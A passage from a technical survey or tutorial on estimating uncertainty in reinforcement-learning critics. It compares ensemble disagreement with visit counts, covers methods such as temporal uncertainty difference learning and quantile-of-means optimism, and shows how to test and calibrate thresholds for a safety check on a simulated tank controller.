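The prior adds noise to the target. If the prior values are independent with a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier tank example, the extra terms have a standard deviation of 0.40, twice the cost limit. The noise is fixed for each transition, so in principle the critic can learn to cancel it exactly, but Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that the noise destabilised learning.

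Their remedy, temporal uncertainty difference learning (TUD), splits each critic into parts with separate training objectives:

| Part | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Base b, shared by all critics | ( r + γb(s′,a′) − b(s,a) )² |
| Corrector c_k | ( g_k(s,a) + c_k(s,a) )² |
| Propagator h_k | ( γ[g_k + c_k + h_k](s′,a′) − h_k(s,a) )² |

The base learns the ordinary Q-value without noise from the priors. The corrector cancels the prior wherever the agent has data, and the propagator carries back whatever the correctors leave uncancelled at later steps. For Drain, the corrector would leave almost none of the prior at the present step, and the propagator would contain 0.9 times the remainder for High in the nearly empty tank. With perfectly flexible networks and fixed targets, the three objectives share a solution that also minimises the ordinary objective. Training the parts on separate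 objectives prevents one from compensating for another's errors.

The disagreement between the critics is the standard deviation of g_k + c_k + h_k. Each critic carries its remainder back with its sign, so errors that recur at several steps add up correctly. The uncertainty Bellman equation doesn't capture this when it pools visits. But the base is the same for every critic, so the observed costs don't affect the disagreement, as with universal value-function uncertainties. For example, two tries of Boost without an accident would reduce the disagreement as much as two that overheated the tank.

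For exploration, DEVOTE propagates the absolute value of the remainder so that positive and negative remainders can't cancel. This gave a stronger exploration signal. In a safety check, using absolute values would inflate the estimates on long routes, for the same reason that adding widths does.

The third problem is loss of plasticity, meaning that a network gradually loses its ability to learn new targets. As the agent explores, the correctors cancel more of the priors, and the propagator has to follow a signal that keeps moving. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, a growing share of neurons in the exploring policy's network became almost inactive, and the agent stopped before it reached the other arm. DEVOTE counters this with soft resets, which at regular intervals mix fresh random weights θ₀ into the trained weights θ:

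θ ← (1 − λ)θ + λθ₀

The resets apply only to the propagator and the exploring policy, so the agent keeps its learned Q-values. Stronger resets let it cover more of the maze. Inactive neurons don't fully explain the poor exploration, since a moderate reset removed nearly all of them and the agent still explored too little. Resets would be risky in a running controller. With the default λ of 0.5, each reset averages every propagator weight with a random one, so the propagated uncertainty is likely to be wrong until the network relearns it.

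With all three remedies, DEVOTE covered more of a spiral maze and more of a running robot's speed range than four other exploration methods did. It matched the best of them on a grid puzzle and earned the highest return in two robot tasks with hidden goals. Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose the length scale separately for each task, after first comparing exploration performance.

### The Cartpole test

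Diaz-Bone and colleagues also tested the quality of TUD's uncertainty estimates separately from their use in exploration. The task was Cartpole, in which a cart on a rail has to swing up a pole and balance it. They froze a partly trained policy and trained only the critics for 2 million steps. They compared TUD with ordinary training of the same critics, using five length scales from 0.5 to 10 and three runs of each.

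The test points combined six positions of the cart and pole, from balanced upright to hanging down while the cart moved fast along the rail, with 20 rotation speeds of the pole. For each of the 120 points, the average return of 16 simulated runs was taken as the correct Q-value. A density estimate from 30,000 visited states ranked the points by how often the policy came near them. The top third counted as known, the bottom third as unknown, and the middle third was left out of the comparison between the two.

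At every length scale, TUD had a higher AUROC for separating known from unknown points and a higher correlation between uncertainty and error. Its estimate of the starting state's value was also closer to the simulated return. Diaz-Bone and colleagues reported these results only as curves, without exact figures. In plots for ℓ = 1, ordinary training produced nearly the same uncertainty everywhere and slightly overestimated the returns. TUD's uncertainty was small where the policy often went and stayed large elsewhere.

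Both methods still made poor predictions for some unfamiliar states, and the correct value sometimes lay outside the one-standard-deviation band, so the uncertainty estimates are not error bars. The test also used only 40 known and 40 unknown points from six positions, which is a small sample for judging how often a flag would miss a bad estimate.

In the same experiment on a simulated running robot, which has many more state variables, TUD improved both measures only when the prior's length scale was at least 2.5. With smaller length scales, ordinary training greatly overestimated the value of the starting state, and TUD was no longer consistently better at detecting unfamiliar states. A designer who can't simulate the correct Q-values has no direct way to tell which length scale is right for the plant.

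## Combining visit counts with ensemble disagreement

In the tank, visit counts and ensemble disagreement give conflicting uncertainty estimates for Boost and Drain. A controller that uses both can avoid some of the mistakes it would make with either one alone. But the two often measure the same uncertainty, and combining them carelessly counts it twice.

### When the two should agree

Suppose an action's outcomes are independent with standard deviation σ, and each critic estimates their average from its own sample of n outcomes. Each estimate then has a standard error of σ/√n, so the critics disagree by about σ/√n. The count width has the same form, β/√n, but the designer must choose β, whereas σ comes from the data.

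This only works if the samples are separate. Bootstrapping imitates separate samples, or the designer can divide the n real outcomes among B critics. Each critic then has only n/B outcomes, so their disagreement is σ√(B/n), which is √B times the error of the overall average. With 400 tries of Low, σ = 0.3 and five critics, the disagreement would be 0.034 and the error of the overall average 0.015. Dividing the disagreement by √B gives an error bar for the average.

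Carrasco-Davis and colleagues point out that an ensemble can also produce a pseudo-count if its critics are trained to predict pure noise, which is how the coin-flip network works. The two signals therefore differ partly in what the networks learn to predict, which is noise of known size for a count and real rewards and costs for disagreement.

### Optimism without a bonus

In June 2026 Cassel and Rosenberg turned this relationship into an exploration algorithm with a near-optimal guarantee and no count bonus. Their agent minimises losses instead of maximising rewards, so an optimistic estimate is one that is too low. The algorithm uses an estimator called the quantile of means. For one action, with outcomes that are never negative and have mean μ, it works as follows:

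1. Put each new outcome into whichever of B batches has the fewest, so that all batches grow at the same rate and no two share data.
2. In each batch, add up the outcomes and divide by their number plus one.
3. Sort the B results from lowest to highest.
4. Take the result at position B/65, rounded up.

The proof uses an inequality that Uriel Feige published in 2004. If m independent outcomes are never negative and have mean μ, their sum divided by m + 1 is below μ with probability at least 1/13, whatever their variance. The extra one in the denominator matters because an outcome can be slightly above its mean almost every time and very rarely zero, and then the plain average of nearly every batch would be above μ.

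So on average, at least B/13 of the B batches give a result below μ, five times as many as step 4 needs. Since the batches are independent, the chance of getting fewer than step 4 needs is at most e^(−B/26). Keeping that chance below 5% takes 78 batches, and the estimate is then the second-lowest result. Five batches are far too few for such a guarantee. The chance that the lowest of five results is below μ is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − (12/13)⁵, or 33%, although with symmetric noise it would be about 97%.

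The estimate also can't be too far below the truth. With high probability it is at least

μ − 1.7 σ√(B/n) − 9RB/n

where R is the largest possible outcome. The middle term shrinks with n like a count bonus and grows with the noise, yet the algorithm never calculates σ or a bonus. The price is a lot of optimism. If the batch averages are roughly normal, the second-lowest of 78 lies about two batch deviations below the mean, which is 18 times the standard error of the overall average.

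Unlike the minimum, a fixed quantile does not keep falling as the designer adds batches. Cassel and other colleagues used the minimum in 2025 for bandits, which are tasks with only one state. According to Cassel and Rosenberg, using a fixed quantile instead removes a logarithmic factor from the regret.

For tasks with many steps, their algorithm keeps a set of batches for each state, action and step of the episode. Before every episode it works backwards from the last step. Batch b supplies an average loss ℓ_b and estimated probabilities P_b of the next state, which give

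Q_b(s,a) = ℓ_b(s,a) + Σ P_b(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The quantile of these B values becomes the Q-value, and V(s) is the lowest Q-value among the actions in s. All batches share the same V as their next-step target. In neural networks, a shared pessimistic target can raise an estimate that it should lower. That can't happen here because each table entry sums next-step values with non-negative weights, so optimism about later steps always makes the estimates for earlier steps more optimistic.

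Over K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the regret is at most of the order of

√(H³SAK)

up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. In terms of the total number of steps T = HK, this is √(H²SAT), compared with √(H⁴SAT) for Q-learning with a Hoeffding bonus. The bound also improves automatically when outcomes are less random. Earlier algorithms achieved that only with complicated bonuses.

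However, the theorem is of little use to a plant operator. For a tank with ten temperature bands, four actions, H = 10 and 100,000 episodes, a 95% guarantee requires 575 batches for every entry. After 400 tries of Low at a given step, at least 175 batches would still be empty, and the estimate would be zero. The full regret bound also has a second term, 1924H³S²A times the cube of a logarithm. For a tank of this size, that term exceeds the largest possible loss until the agent has run several trillion episodes.

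The algorithm is also model-based and needs a table. It has no count bonus, but it stores the size of each batch and has to recognise when a state recurs. Cassel and Rosenberg leave open whether the approach extends to neural networks.

A safety check would need the opposite bias, a cost estimate that is too high. For a cost between 0 and 1, applying the estimator to one minus the cost and then subtracting the result from one gives this bias. Suppose all the cost comes from immediate overheating. With 78 batches, Boost's two tries leave 76 empty. Each empty batch gives a cost of 1, so Boost fails the check even though neither try overheated the tank.

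But Low would fail too, because its 400 tries come to about five per batch, and the second-highest cost among 78 batches of that size is typically about 0.5. Low would need roughly 4,000 tries to pass a limit of 0.2.

### Where they part

The tank's five critics have no such guarantee. The next table uses their mean cost plus either one standard deviation of their estimates or one count width (1/√n). An action passes if this sum is at most 0.2.

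| Action | Visits | Mean cost | Mean plus disagreement | Mean plus count width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 0.10 | 0.106, pass | 0.150, pass |
| High | 9 | 0.14 | 0.227, fail | 0.473, fail |
| Boost | 2 | 0.05 | 0.056, pass | 0.757, fail |
| Drain | 400 | 0.14 | 0.239, fail | 0.190, pass |

Low has plenty of data, and its critics agree. High has only nine tries, so the critics' resampled datasets differ a good deal.

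Boost passes the disagreement check because its critics give similar estimates after two lucky tries. Using a larger multiple of the deviation as the safety margin would not fix this. Boost has the same disagreement as Low and a lower mean, so Low would fail before Boost as the multiple increased. Random prior functions with a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, would raise Boost's disagreement to about 0.10, but Boost would still pass at about 0.15.

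Drain passes the visit-count check because its count leaves out the policy's next action, High in the nearly empty tank, which has been tried only four times. The critics' disagreement about Drain can reflect the uncertainty about that next action.

The table uses β = 1, but any value from about 0.22 to 1.2 produces the same four decisions.

A quick calculation can show what kind of conflict has occurred. If all the cost comes from immediate overheating, an action with estimated cost q has σ = √(q(1 − q)), and sampling alone should produce a disagreement of about σ/√n:

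| Action | Expected from sampling | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| High | 0.116 | 0.087 |
| Boost | 0.154 | 0.006 |
| Drain | 0.017 | 0.099 |

The spread among Boost's critics is 1/24 of what sampling predicts after two tries, so their agreement must come from shared assumptions. Drain's critics disagree nearly six times as much as sampling predicts. The excess must come from something other than the present step's outcomes, either the policy's later actions or poorly trained critics, but the calculation can't show which. With only five critics, a spread within a factor of two of the prediction would mean little.

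Some errors leave both signals low. If scale builds up on the heater after 400 uses of Low, the count remains high, and all the critics have learned from the same outdated record. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues describe the general problem. An ensemble can collapse onto a single wrong estimate, while a count does not measure how far the estimate is from its target. They therefore add the squared distance between the target and the critics' mean to the squared disagreement:

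(y − m)² + u²

Here y is the target, m is the critics' mean and u is their disagreement. In the tank, we could infer the scale from a long run of targets above the estimate for Low, but not from a single target, because it contains the noise of that try. For example, one overheating makes (y − m)² equal to 0.81 for Low, even when the estimate of 0.10 is correct.

### Five ways to combine them

The agent rejects an action if either m + u or m + β/√n exceeds the limit. This rule rejects both Boost and Drain, so only Low passes. An unsafe action gets through only if both checks miss it, but the agent loses any safe action that either check wrongly rejects, so it needs a fallback more often.

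**Taking the larger width** sets the width to max(u, β/√n). For a yes-or-no decision against one limit, this is the same as rejecting an action if either check fails. Unlike the separate checks, it also gives the agent a single number, which it can use, for example, to rank several rejected actions. Neither rule adds the two widths together, so neither counts the same uncertainty twice.

The width can be a **weighted sum** of the ensemble disagreement and the count term, au + bβ/√n, where the designer chooses a and b. If both signals measure the same sampling error, adding them at full weight doubles the width, and the action needs four times as many tries to pass. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a smaller width. This is correct when the two errors are independent, and when they are identical the action needs twice as many tries.

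Weights that add up to one avoid the inflation, but they let a low value of one signal dilute a high value of the other. With a fifth of the weight on disagreement and four fifths on the count, Drain's width falls to 0.0598, just low enough to pass.

One rule uses the visit count n to set the local variance at each step to β²/n, and trains a network to propagate that variance back to earlier steps with the uncertainty Bellman equation. Under this rule, Drain fails even without the ensemble. However, the rule can't reveal badly trained critics, because the width doesn't depend on their estimates.

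The propagating network can itself be wrong where it has no data. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, guard against this by combining propagation with a maximum. If û is the network's output and η the local variance, they use

max( û, η/(1 − γ²) )

The second expression is the total variance if every later step is as uncertain as the present one, since η + γ²η + γ⁴η + … = η/(1 − γ²). An unfamiliar action therefore always gets a high variance, whatever the network outputs. This suits exploration but makes the tank controller very cautious. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, even Low gets a width of at least 0.115 and fails at 0.215, which leaves the controller with no acceptable action. With β = 0.5, Low can still pass.

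When each critic in an ensemble learns from its own target, the disagreement between critics already includes uncertainty about later steps. Propagating that disagreement again, or adding it to a propagated count-based uncertainty, counts the uncertainty about later steps more than once. When the critics share a target, their disagreement leaves out this later uncertainty, so it needs to be propagated.

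**The count can determine when to use disagreement.** The width is u if the count is at least some minimum n₀, and β/√n otherwise. High and Boost then fail because their counts are too low, Drain fails because its disagreement is too large, and Low passes. Each action uses only one width, so again no uncertainty is counted twice.

The cost limit can determine the minimum visit count. If the limit is a 20% chance of overheating the tank immediately, an action at the limit has a 0.8¹⁴, or 4%, chance of going 14 tries without an accident. After 14 tries, the data on an action whose immediate risk is over the limit will almost certainly include an accident, which lets the bootstrapped critics disagree. The rule needs a real count, though, or a pseudo-count that is accurate around 14.

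The five rules give the same four decisions in the tank but require different amounts of data. The last column below shows how many tries High would need to pass if its mean cost stayed at 0.14 and its disagreement kept shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. The row for the propagated count assumes that the policy follows Low, High or Boost with Low, and that the operator takes over after that second action.

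| Rule (β = 1) | Low | High | Boost | Drain | Tries before High passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either objects, or larger width | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 278 |
| Sum of widths | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 442 |
| Root of summed squares | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 297 |
| Propagated count | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 635 |
| Disagreement after 14 tries | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 19 |

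Much of the difference between 19 and 278 comes from setting β = 1, almost three times the standard deviation of High's outcomes. Replacing β with the estimated noise, 0.35 for High, would reduce 278 to 34.

Using the estimated noise in place of a fixed β weakens the check for actions with few tries, where the agent most needs it, because a cost estimate that is too low also makes the noise look too small. Boost's estimated cost of 0.05 implies a noise level of 0.22, so its width would be 0.15 and it would fail only narrowly, at 0.204. If the critics had estimated 0.04, it would have passed. A designer can avoid this by keeping β fixed until an action has been tried n₀ times and using the estimated noise only after that.

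Using the visit count to decide when to rely on ensemble disagreement seems the best starting point for a controller whose main danger is an untried action. This method needs the least data from actions that turn out to be safe, and two lucky tries aren't enough for an action to pass. Because it relies on disagreement for every familiar action, it needs critics that propagate uncertainty back from later steps.

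### Comparisons in experiments

Most experiments with these signals measure how well an agent explores, which is only indirect evidence of whether a signal can detect a wrong Q-value.

An early test of a weighted sum came from Sankaranarayanan, Sycara and colleagues (2018), in *Combining Model-Free Q-Ensembles and Model-Based Approaches for Informed Exploration*. Their agent played the Atari game Ms. Pacman with five critics and a network that predicted the next screen for each action. It chose the action with the highest score

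m + λu − εf

where f measured how closely the predicted screen resembled the last 20 screens, and ε decreased over time. The combination often earned more than the ensemble alone and reached high scores within 500,000 frames, but the results depended heavily on the random seed. The experiment had no agent that used visit frequency without the ensemble, and a memory of 20 screens is a very short count. It therefore doesn't show how much each signal contributed.

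Another of their designs fed the predicted screens to the critics and chose the action with the most disagreement. It failed, with scores still between 400 and 800 after 2.5 million steps. The predicted screens were noisy and unlike anything in the critics' training data, so disagreement was high for actions with badly predicted screens, whether or not the agent had explored them. In a plant, a faulty sensor could likewise cause high disagreement about actions the controller has already explored.

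Oren and colleagues tested visit counts in Deep Sea, a standard exploration task. The agent starts at the top left of a square grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right. The only large reward is at the bottom right, and each move to the right carries a small penalty. On a 40 × 40 grid, an agent that acts at random has almost no chance of reaching the large reward.

Their agents plan with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of actions before each move. All the agents in this comparison used a learned model of the game:

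| Use of count-based uncertainty | Runs that reached the goal | Average steps, successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Carried back through the search | 100% of 23 | 14,339 |
| Added after an ordinary search | 57% of 21 | 29,945 |
| None | 0% of 20 | – |

The results depended heavily on how the agent carried the counts back, although the counts came from the same method. The counter used the true model of the game to identify the real state behind each simulated one, and few plants could provide such a model. Oren and colleagues also ran agents with random network distillation, and one reached the goal after 10,539 steps on average. That agent planned with the true model, so the difference doesn't show that distillation is better than counting.

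Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan (2023), in *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, compared disagreement with counts directly. Their two critics predict distributions of returns, one with quantiles and the other with probabilities for fixed values. Because the critics share a target, the agent uses the distance between their predictions only as a local uncertainty. It trains a separate estimate, the bonus, to carry this uncertainty back from later steps.

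Zanger and colleagues mapped inverse counts, disagreement and the bonus over the whole Deep Sea grid at several points during training. Much like the inverse counts, disagreement shrank as the agent visited more of the grid. The bonus at the starting position stayed high after many visits, as it should, because the agent had not yet seen where its later moves could lead. This supports the idea that disagreement between critics with a shared target is a local signal, like a count.

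The comparison was visual, without a correlation or error rate. The setting also favoured agreement between the signals, because this version of Deep Sea is deterministic and one of the two critics had a strong random prior, which the tank's critics lack.

In the same paper, a version with independently trained critics and no propagation explored clearly worse on grids of up to 100 × 100. In theory, independent targets should be enough to carry disagreement back. Two critics may be too few for this to work reliably, and the result is a reason not to assume that it does.

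In 2023, Yin and colleagues used four measures of uncertainty to decide where an agent should resume exploring in a simulator: ensemble disagreement, covariance widths, approximate visit counts and random network distillation. The simulator could return to any earlier state, and the agent restarted from the one with the highest uncertainty.

The experiment that came closest to comparing disagreement with counts used a 50 × 50 Deep Sea and the covariance width, a generalised count. When agents had to start each attempt from the top, only the agent with an ensemble of 20 critics earned significantly more than zero within 300,000 steps. An agent that added covariance widths to its Q-values when choosing actions did not. Its widths covered only the present step, while each critic in the ensemble learned from its own estimates for later steps. Both agents did much better when they could restart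 from uncertain states, probably because they no longer needed a signal that led them there step by step. The two agents also chose actions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty measure.

Choosing the most uncertain state didn't always help. In a hard version of a pole swing-up task, the ensemble agent learned about as fast from randomly chosen earlier states as from those with the most disagreement. Yin and colleagues tested counts and random network distillation on Atari games instead, so they never compared approximate counts with ensembles on the same task. In Montezuma's Revenge, counts scored 6,235 and distillation scored 5,534, with overlapping margins of error.

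A small experiment by Carrasco-Davis and colleagues in 2025 gives a cleaner comparison, because the correct values are known. An agent estimates the average reward of five options. All five average 2, but the standard deviation of their rewards rises from 0.1 to 2.1. The agent has one stored result for each option and must decide which to learn from next. One version gives priority to options it has updated least often, using 1/√(1 + n). Another uses the information gain

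½ ln( 1 + E/A )

where E is the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty, including the squared distance to the target, and A is the estimated variance of the outcomes.

Inverse counts led to more accurate estimates than the usual method, which prioritizes large prediction errors and so keeps returning to the noisiest options. Information gain did better still, and came close to the results of using the true error, which only the experimenters knew. Counts did worse than information gain because ten updates count the same whether the option is noisy or quiet. The ensemble also benefited from the distance to the target and the division by A, so the result doesn't show how much disagreement alone helped. The experiment was also about choosing which data to learn from, and every option already had data. It didn't include an action like Boost, with two lucky tries and critics that agree.

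## Testing the signal and setting a threshold

An uncertainty estimate is useful for control only if it is large where the Q-value is badly wrong. To check this, a designer has to compare the critics' estimates with the reward or cost the policy actually accumulates.

### Measuring the true Q-values

Suppose the tank's operator has an accurate simulator that can start from any state. The test then has four steps:

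1. Freeze the policy and the critics. A Q-value belongs to one policy, so the correct answer would keep changing if the policy kept learning.
2. Choose pairs of state and action, some from conditions the policy often meets and some from conditions it rarely or never meets. Include actions that the policy itself would choose.
3. From each pair, take the action, follow the frozen policy and add up the discounted costs. Repeat this run (a rollout) many times and average the totals.
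4. Compare that average with the critics' mean estimate and their disagreement.

With a discount of 0.9, everything after the 44th step carries less than 1% of the weight, so short rollouts are enough. Diaz-Bone and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 and rollouts of up to 2,500 steps in their Cartpole test.

Estimating a rare cost accurately takes many rollouts. If an action has a 20% chance of overheating the tank at once, the cost of one rollout has a standard deviation of 0.4. The average of 16 rollouts has a standard error of 0.10, which is half the cost limit, and even a perfect critic would appear to be wrong by about 0.08. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes 400 rollouts.

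Suppose the operator runs them for the four actions in "warm" and gets these results:

| Action | Mean estimate | Disagreement | True cost | Estimate minus truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| High | 0.14 | 0.087 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Boost | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.40 | −0.35 |
| Drain | 0.14 | 0.099 | 0.22 | −0.08 |

A real test needs hundreds of pairs, but four are enough to show how the measures work.

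**Interval coverage** is the share of pairs whose true value lies within a stated interval, such as the mean plus or minus two deviations. If the errors were normal and the deviations correct, coverage would be about 95%. Here it is 75%, because Boost's interval runs only from 0.04 to 0.06 and misses the true value. Very wide intervals always have high coverage, so the designer should report interval width too.

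**Rank correlation** replaces the uncertainties and the absolute errors with their ranks and correlates the two lists. A value of 1 means that more uncertain estimates are always further from the truth. The tank's critics score about 0.11, but they would score 1 without Boost, which has a low uncertainty and a large error.

**AUROC** measures how well the uncertainty separates unfamiliar pairs from familiar ones, and 0.5 is chance level. The result depends on what counts as unfamiliar. If the operator counts only visits to the current action, High and Boost are unfamiliar and the critics' AUROC is 0.38, worse than chance. But the policy follows Drain with an action it has tried only four times, and if Drain also counts as unfamiliar, the AUROC is 0.83. The labels should therefore reflect the whole route the policy would follow. They also shouldn't come from the signal being tested, since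 a visit count would score perfectly on labels based on visit counts.

**Signed bias** is the average of the estimate minus the truth, and here it is −0.12. The other three measures either don't account for the direction of the error or don't use the error at all.

### Why the sign matters most for cost

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that underestimating the cost can produce an unsafe policy, whereas a reward critic only has to rank the actions correctly.

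The designer should compute the bias separately for familiar and unfamiliar pairs, and for estimates just below the limit, because correcting for the average bias isn't enough. In the tank, adding the average bias of 0.12 to every cost estimate gives 0.22 for Low, 0.26 for High, 0.17 for Boost and 0.26 for Drain. With a limit of 0.2, the controller would then reject every action except Boost, the most dangerous of the four.

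The signal also needs a separate test on the actions that the policy chooses, because picking the lowest of several noisy cost estimates tends to select one that is too low.

### When rollouts would be unsafe

An operator without a simulator can check the critics by hiding data that the agent already has, which is safer than overheating a real tank 400 times. The operator can retrain the critics on nine of the 400 tries of Low and measure their errors on the other 391. If the critics don't disagree more after losing most of the data, their disagreement won't reveal a real gap in the data either. This test works only for actions with plenty of data to hide, and if a different policy chose the actions after a try, the later costs recorded for that try are wrong for the test.

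Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, deal with that mismatch by reweighting the records. They take k recorded steps and complete the return with a draw from a learned distribution of what comes later:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏG′

For each of those steps, the new policy's probability of the recorded action is divided by the old policy's. Each record then gets a weight proportional to the product of these ratios. A larger k means relying more on real outcomes and less on the learned distribution, but it also makes the weights vary more.

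Suppose the old policy followed Drain with High in 4 of the 400 records and with Low in the rest, while the new policy always chooses High. Reweighting gives those four records a weight of 100 each and the other 396 a weight of zero, so the test of Drain uses only four tries. The theorem behind the method requires the old policy to have had a reasonable chance of taking every action, so it doesn't cover untried actions.

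A weaker test needs only recorded transitions. If a cost estimate is meant to be pessimistic, it should be at least as large as the cost of the next step plus the discounted estimate for what follows. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, ran this check on four cost critics. Writing Q⁺ for the highest of the four estimates, a transition passes if

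Q⁺(s,a) ≥ c + γ min Q⁺(s′,a′)

where the minimum is over the candidate actions in a predicted next state. They used 50 new tasks in each of five environments. In the first three environments below, goals and obstacles lay in places that were rare in training. The two running robots had new target speeds from within the training range. The shortfall is the average amount by which the estimate was too low, counting passes as zero. Its units differ between environments.

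| Environment | Passed, critics' mean | Passed, highest critic | Shortfall, mean | Shortfall, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room (grid) | 66.7% | 72.2% | 169.0 | 67.2 |
| Point robot | 93.2% | 89.8% | 0.053 | 0.248 |
| Car robot | 78.6% | 89.8% | 11.0 | 0.104 |
| Half-cheetah (running) | 72.8% | 70.5% | 0.257 | 0.386 |
| Ant (running) | 88.6% | 89.9% | 1.089 | 0.719 |

Even the pessimistic estimate failed on 10% to 30% of transitions. Taking the highest critic's estimate helped in three environments and hurt in two. It can hurt because it raises both sides of the inequality. Suppose two critics both give the present action a cost of 0.12, but give the next one 0.05 and 0.20, and the step itself has zero cost. The mean passes, since 0.12 is more than 0.9 × 0.125 ≈ 0.11, but the highest estimate fails, since 0.12 is less than 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18.

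These percentages don't measure how often the estimates cover the true cost. A critic that predicts zero cost everywhere passes the check on every step without an accident, while a correct critic that gives an action a 10% risk fails whenever the accident happens. The check can detect critics whose estimates are inconsistent with each other, but testing whether the estimates are right requires real or reweighted returns.

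### Counting what a flag misses

To turn the uncertainty into a decision, the designer picks a threshold and flags every pair above it. Suppose a test has 200 pairs, and 40 of them have large errors, say above 0.1. The flag marks 46 pairs and catches 30 of the 40:

| | Large error | Small error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 16 | 46 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 144 | 154 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

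Recall, the share of bad estimates that are flagged, is 30/40, or 75%. Precision, the share of flagged estimates that are bad, is 30/46, or 65%. Of the 154 unflagged pairs, 10 (6.5%) still have bad estimates. This last figure matters most for a controller that relies on every unflagged estimate.

The recall is uncertain too, because there are only 40 bad pairs. Its 95% interval runs from about 60% to 86%. The designer should also choose the threshold on one set of pairs and report these figures on another, because a threshold tuned on the test pairs will usually perform better on them than on new pairs.

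Precision depends on how common bad estimates are, and they are usually more common in a test set than in daily operation. Suppose 2% of estimates are badly wrong in daily use, and the flag still catches 75% of them and wrongly marks 10% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 decisions, it marks 150 bad estimates and 980 good ones, so its precision is 13%. The share of bad estimates among the unflagged falls to 0.6%, but the policy may favor actions with those bad estimates if they predict high reward and low cost.

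### Thresholds from ordinary operation

True returns are hard to obtain, so designers often set the threshold just above the uncertainty values they see under normal conditions. Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, did this for a simulated car, using ten critics with random priors. They measured uncertainty as the critics' standard deviation divided by their mean. In test drives like those in training, this ratio settled at an average of 0.04 for the chosen actions, with a 99th percentile of 0.15, so they set the threshold at 0.2.

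They then made the other cars drive faster than in training, at up to 20 metres per second instead of 8 to 12. The share of drives with at least one flag rose with the speed, as it should.

The percentile controls only the rate of false alarms. The simulated car made four decisions a second, so a threshold at the 99th percentile would have flagged about 144 ordinary decisions an hour. Normal operation provides few examples of bad estimates, so it gives little evidence of how many would stay below the threshold. Hoel and colleagues also noted that actions the agent didn't choose often had higher ratios, so a threshold set on chosen actions will flag more often when the controller applies it to every candidate action.

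Dividing the disagreement by the mean makes the threshold independent of the reward's units, but it works badly for costs. The tank's ratios are 0.06 for Low, 0.62 for High, 0.13 for Boost and 0.71 for Drain, so Boost still passes a threshold of 0.2. An action with a mean cost of 0.001 and a disagreement of 0.001 has a ratio of 1 and fails, although it is almost certainly safe.

### What conformal calibration adds

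Conformal prediction turns this kind of percentile into a guarantee. The designer scores n calibration cases that were not used in training and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure rate δ, the threshold is the score at position (n+1)(1−δ), rounded up. With 99 cases and δ = 0.05, it is the 95th smallest score. A new case's score exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 5%, because it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, no finite threshold can guarantee the 5% limit.

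The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely, but it requires no assumption about the shape of the errors or the quality of the critics. Successive steps of one run aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the last, and neither are runs from before and after a policy change.

The score determines what the guarantee covers. If the score is the uncertainty measured in normal operation, the threshold limits false alarms. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) calibrate an ensemble this way in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, though their ensemble predicts the next state instead of a Q-value. Because the steps within a run are dependent, they give each whole run a single score, a high percentile of its uncertainties. This guarantees that most new runs in normal operation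 will have few steps above the threshold.

They also tested how much the threshold matters, using a simulated car whose data contained no visits to the unsafe region:

| Threshold | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, minus 0.3 | 96% | 85% |
| Calibrated | 95% | 93% |
| Calibrated, plus 0.3 | 43% | 98% |

A threshold that was too low restricted movement somewhat, while one that was too high missed more than half of the danger. The calibration used only ordinary data, so its guarantee did not cover the 95% figure.

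To calibrate an error bar for costs, the score can be the true cost minus the mean estimate, divided by the disagreement. Suppose the 95th smallest of 99 such scores is 3.2. The upper estimate for any pair is then its mean plus 3.2 times its disagreement, and it will be high enough for at least 95% of new pairs on average. The upper estimate is 0.42 for High but only 0.07 for Boost, whose disagreement is tiny even after multiplying by 3.2. The 95% applies to all pairs together, so the upper estimate for Boost can still be too low every time.

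The true cost in this score must be an average over many rollouts. If the designer uses single outcomes instead, the interval must also cover the randomness of each try. Even Low's interval would then have to include the cost of overheating, which happens in about a tenth of its tries. Gan and colleagues' intervals are for the return of a single run, so they have to cover this randomness. In two small simulated tasks, they covered close to the intended 90% of returns, both with and without a change of policy, while uncalibrated quantiles covered too few. The theorem lowers the guaranteed coverage by one term for errors in the weights and another for errors in the learned distribution, so the guarantee weakens as those two estimates get worse.

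In *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026), an agent that learns from fixed data calibrates the disagreement among its critics by dividing it by a high percentile of their prediction errors on held-out transitions. This puts different tasks on a common scale, but Upadhyay says it gives no guarantee for individual states. Removing the division lowered the score on one hopping dataset from 59.3 to 16.1. The size of that drop is unreliable, because the comparison used a single random seed and the full method averages 101.6 on the same dataset in the main results. The agent also subtracts a multiple of the raw disagreement from its targets, and no single multiple worked well on all tasks.

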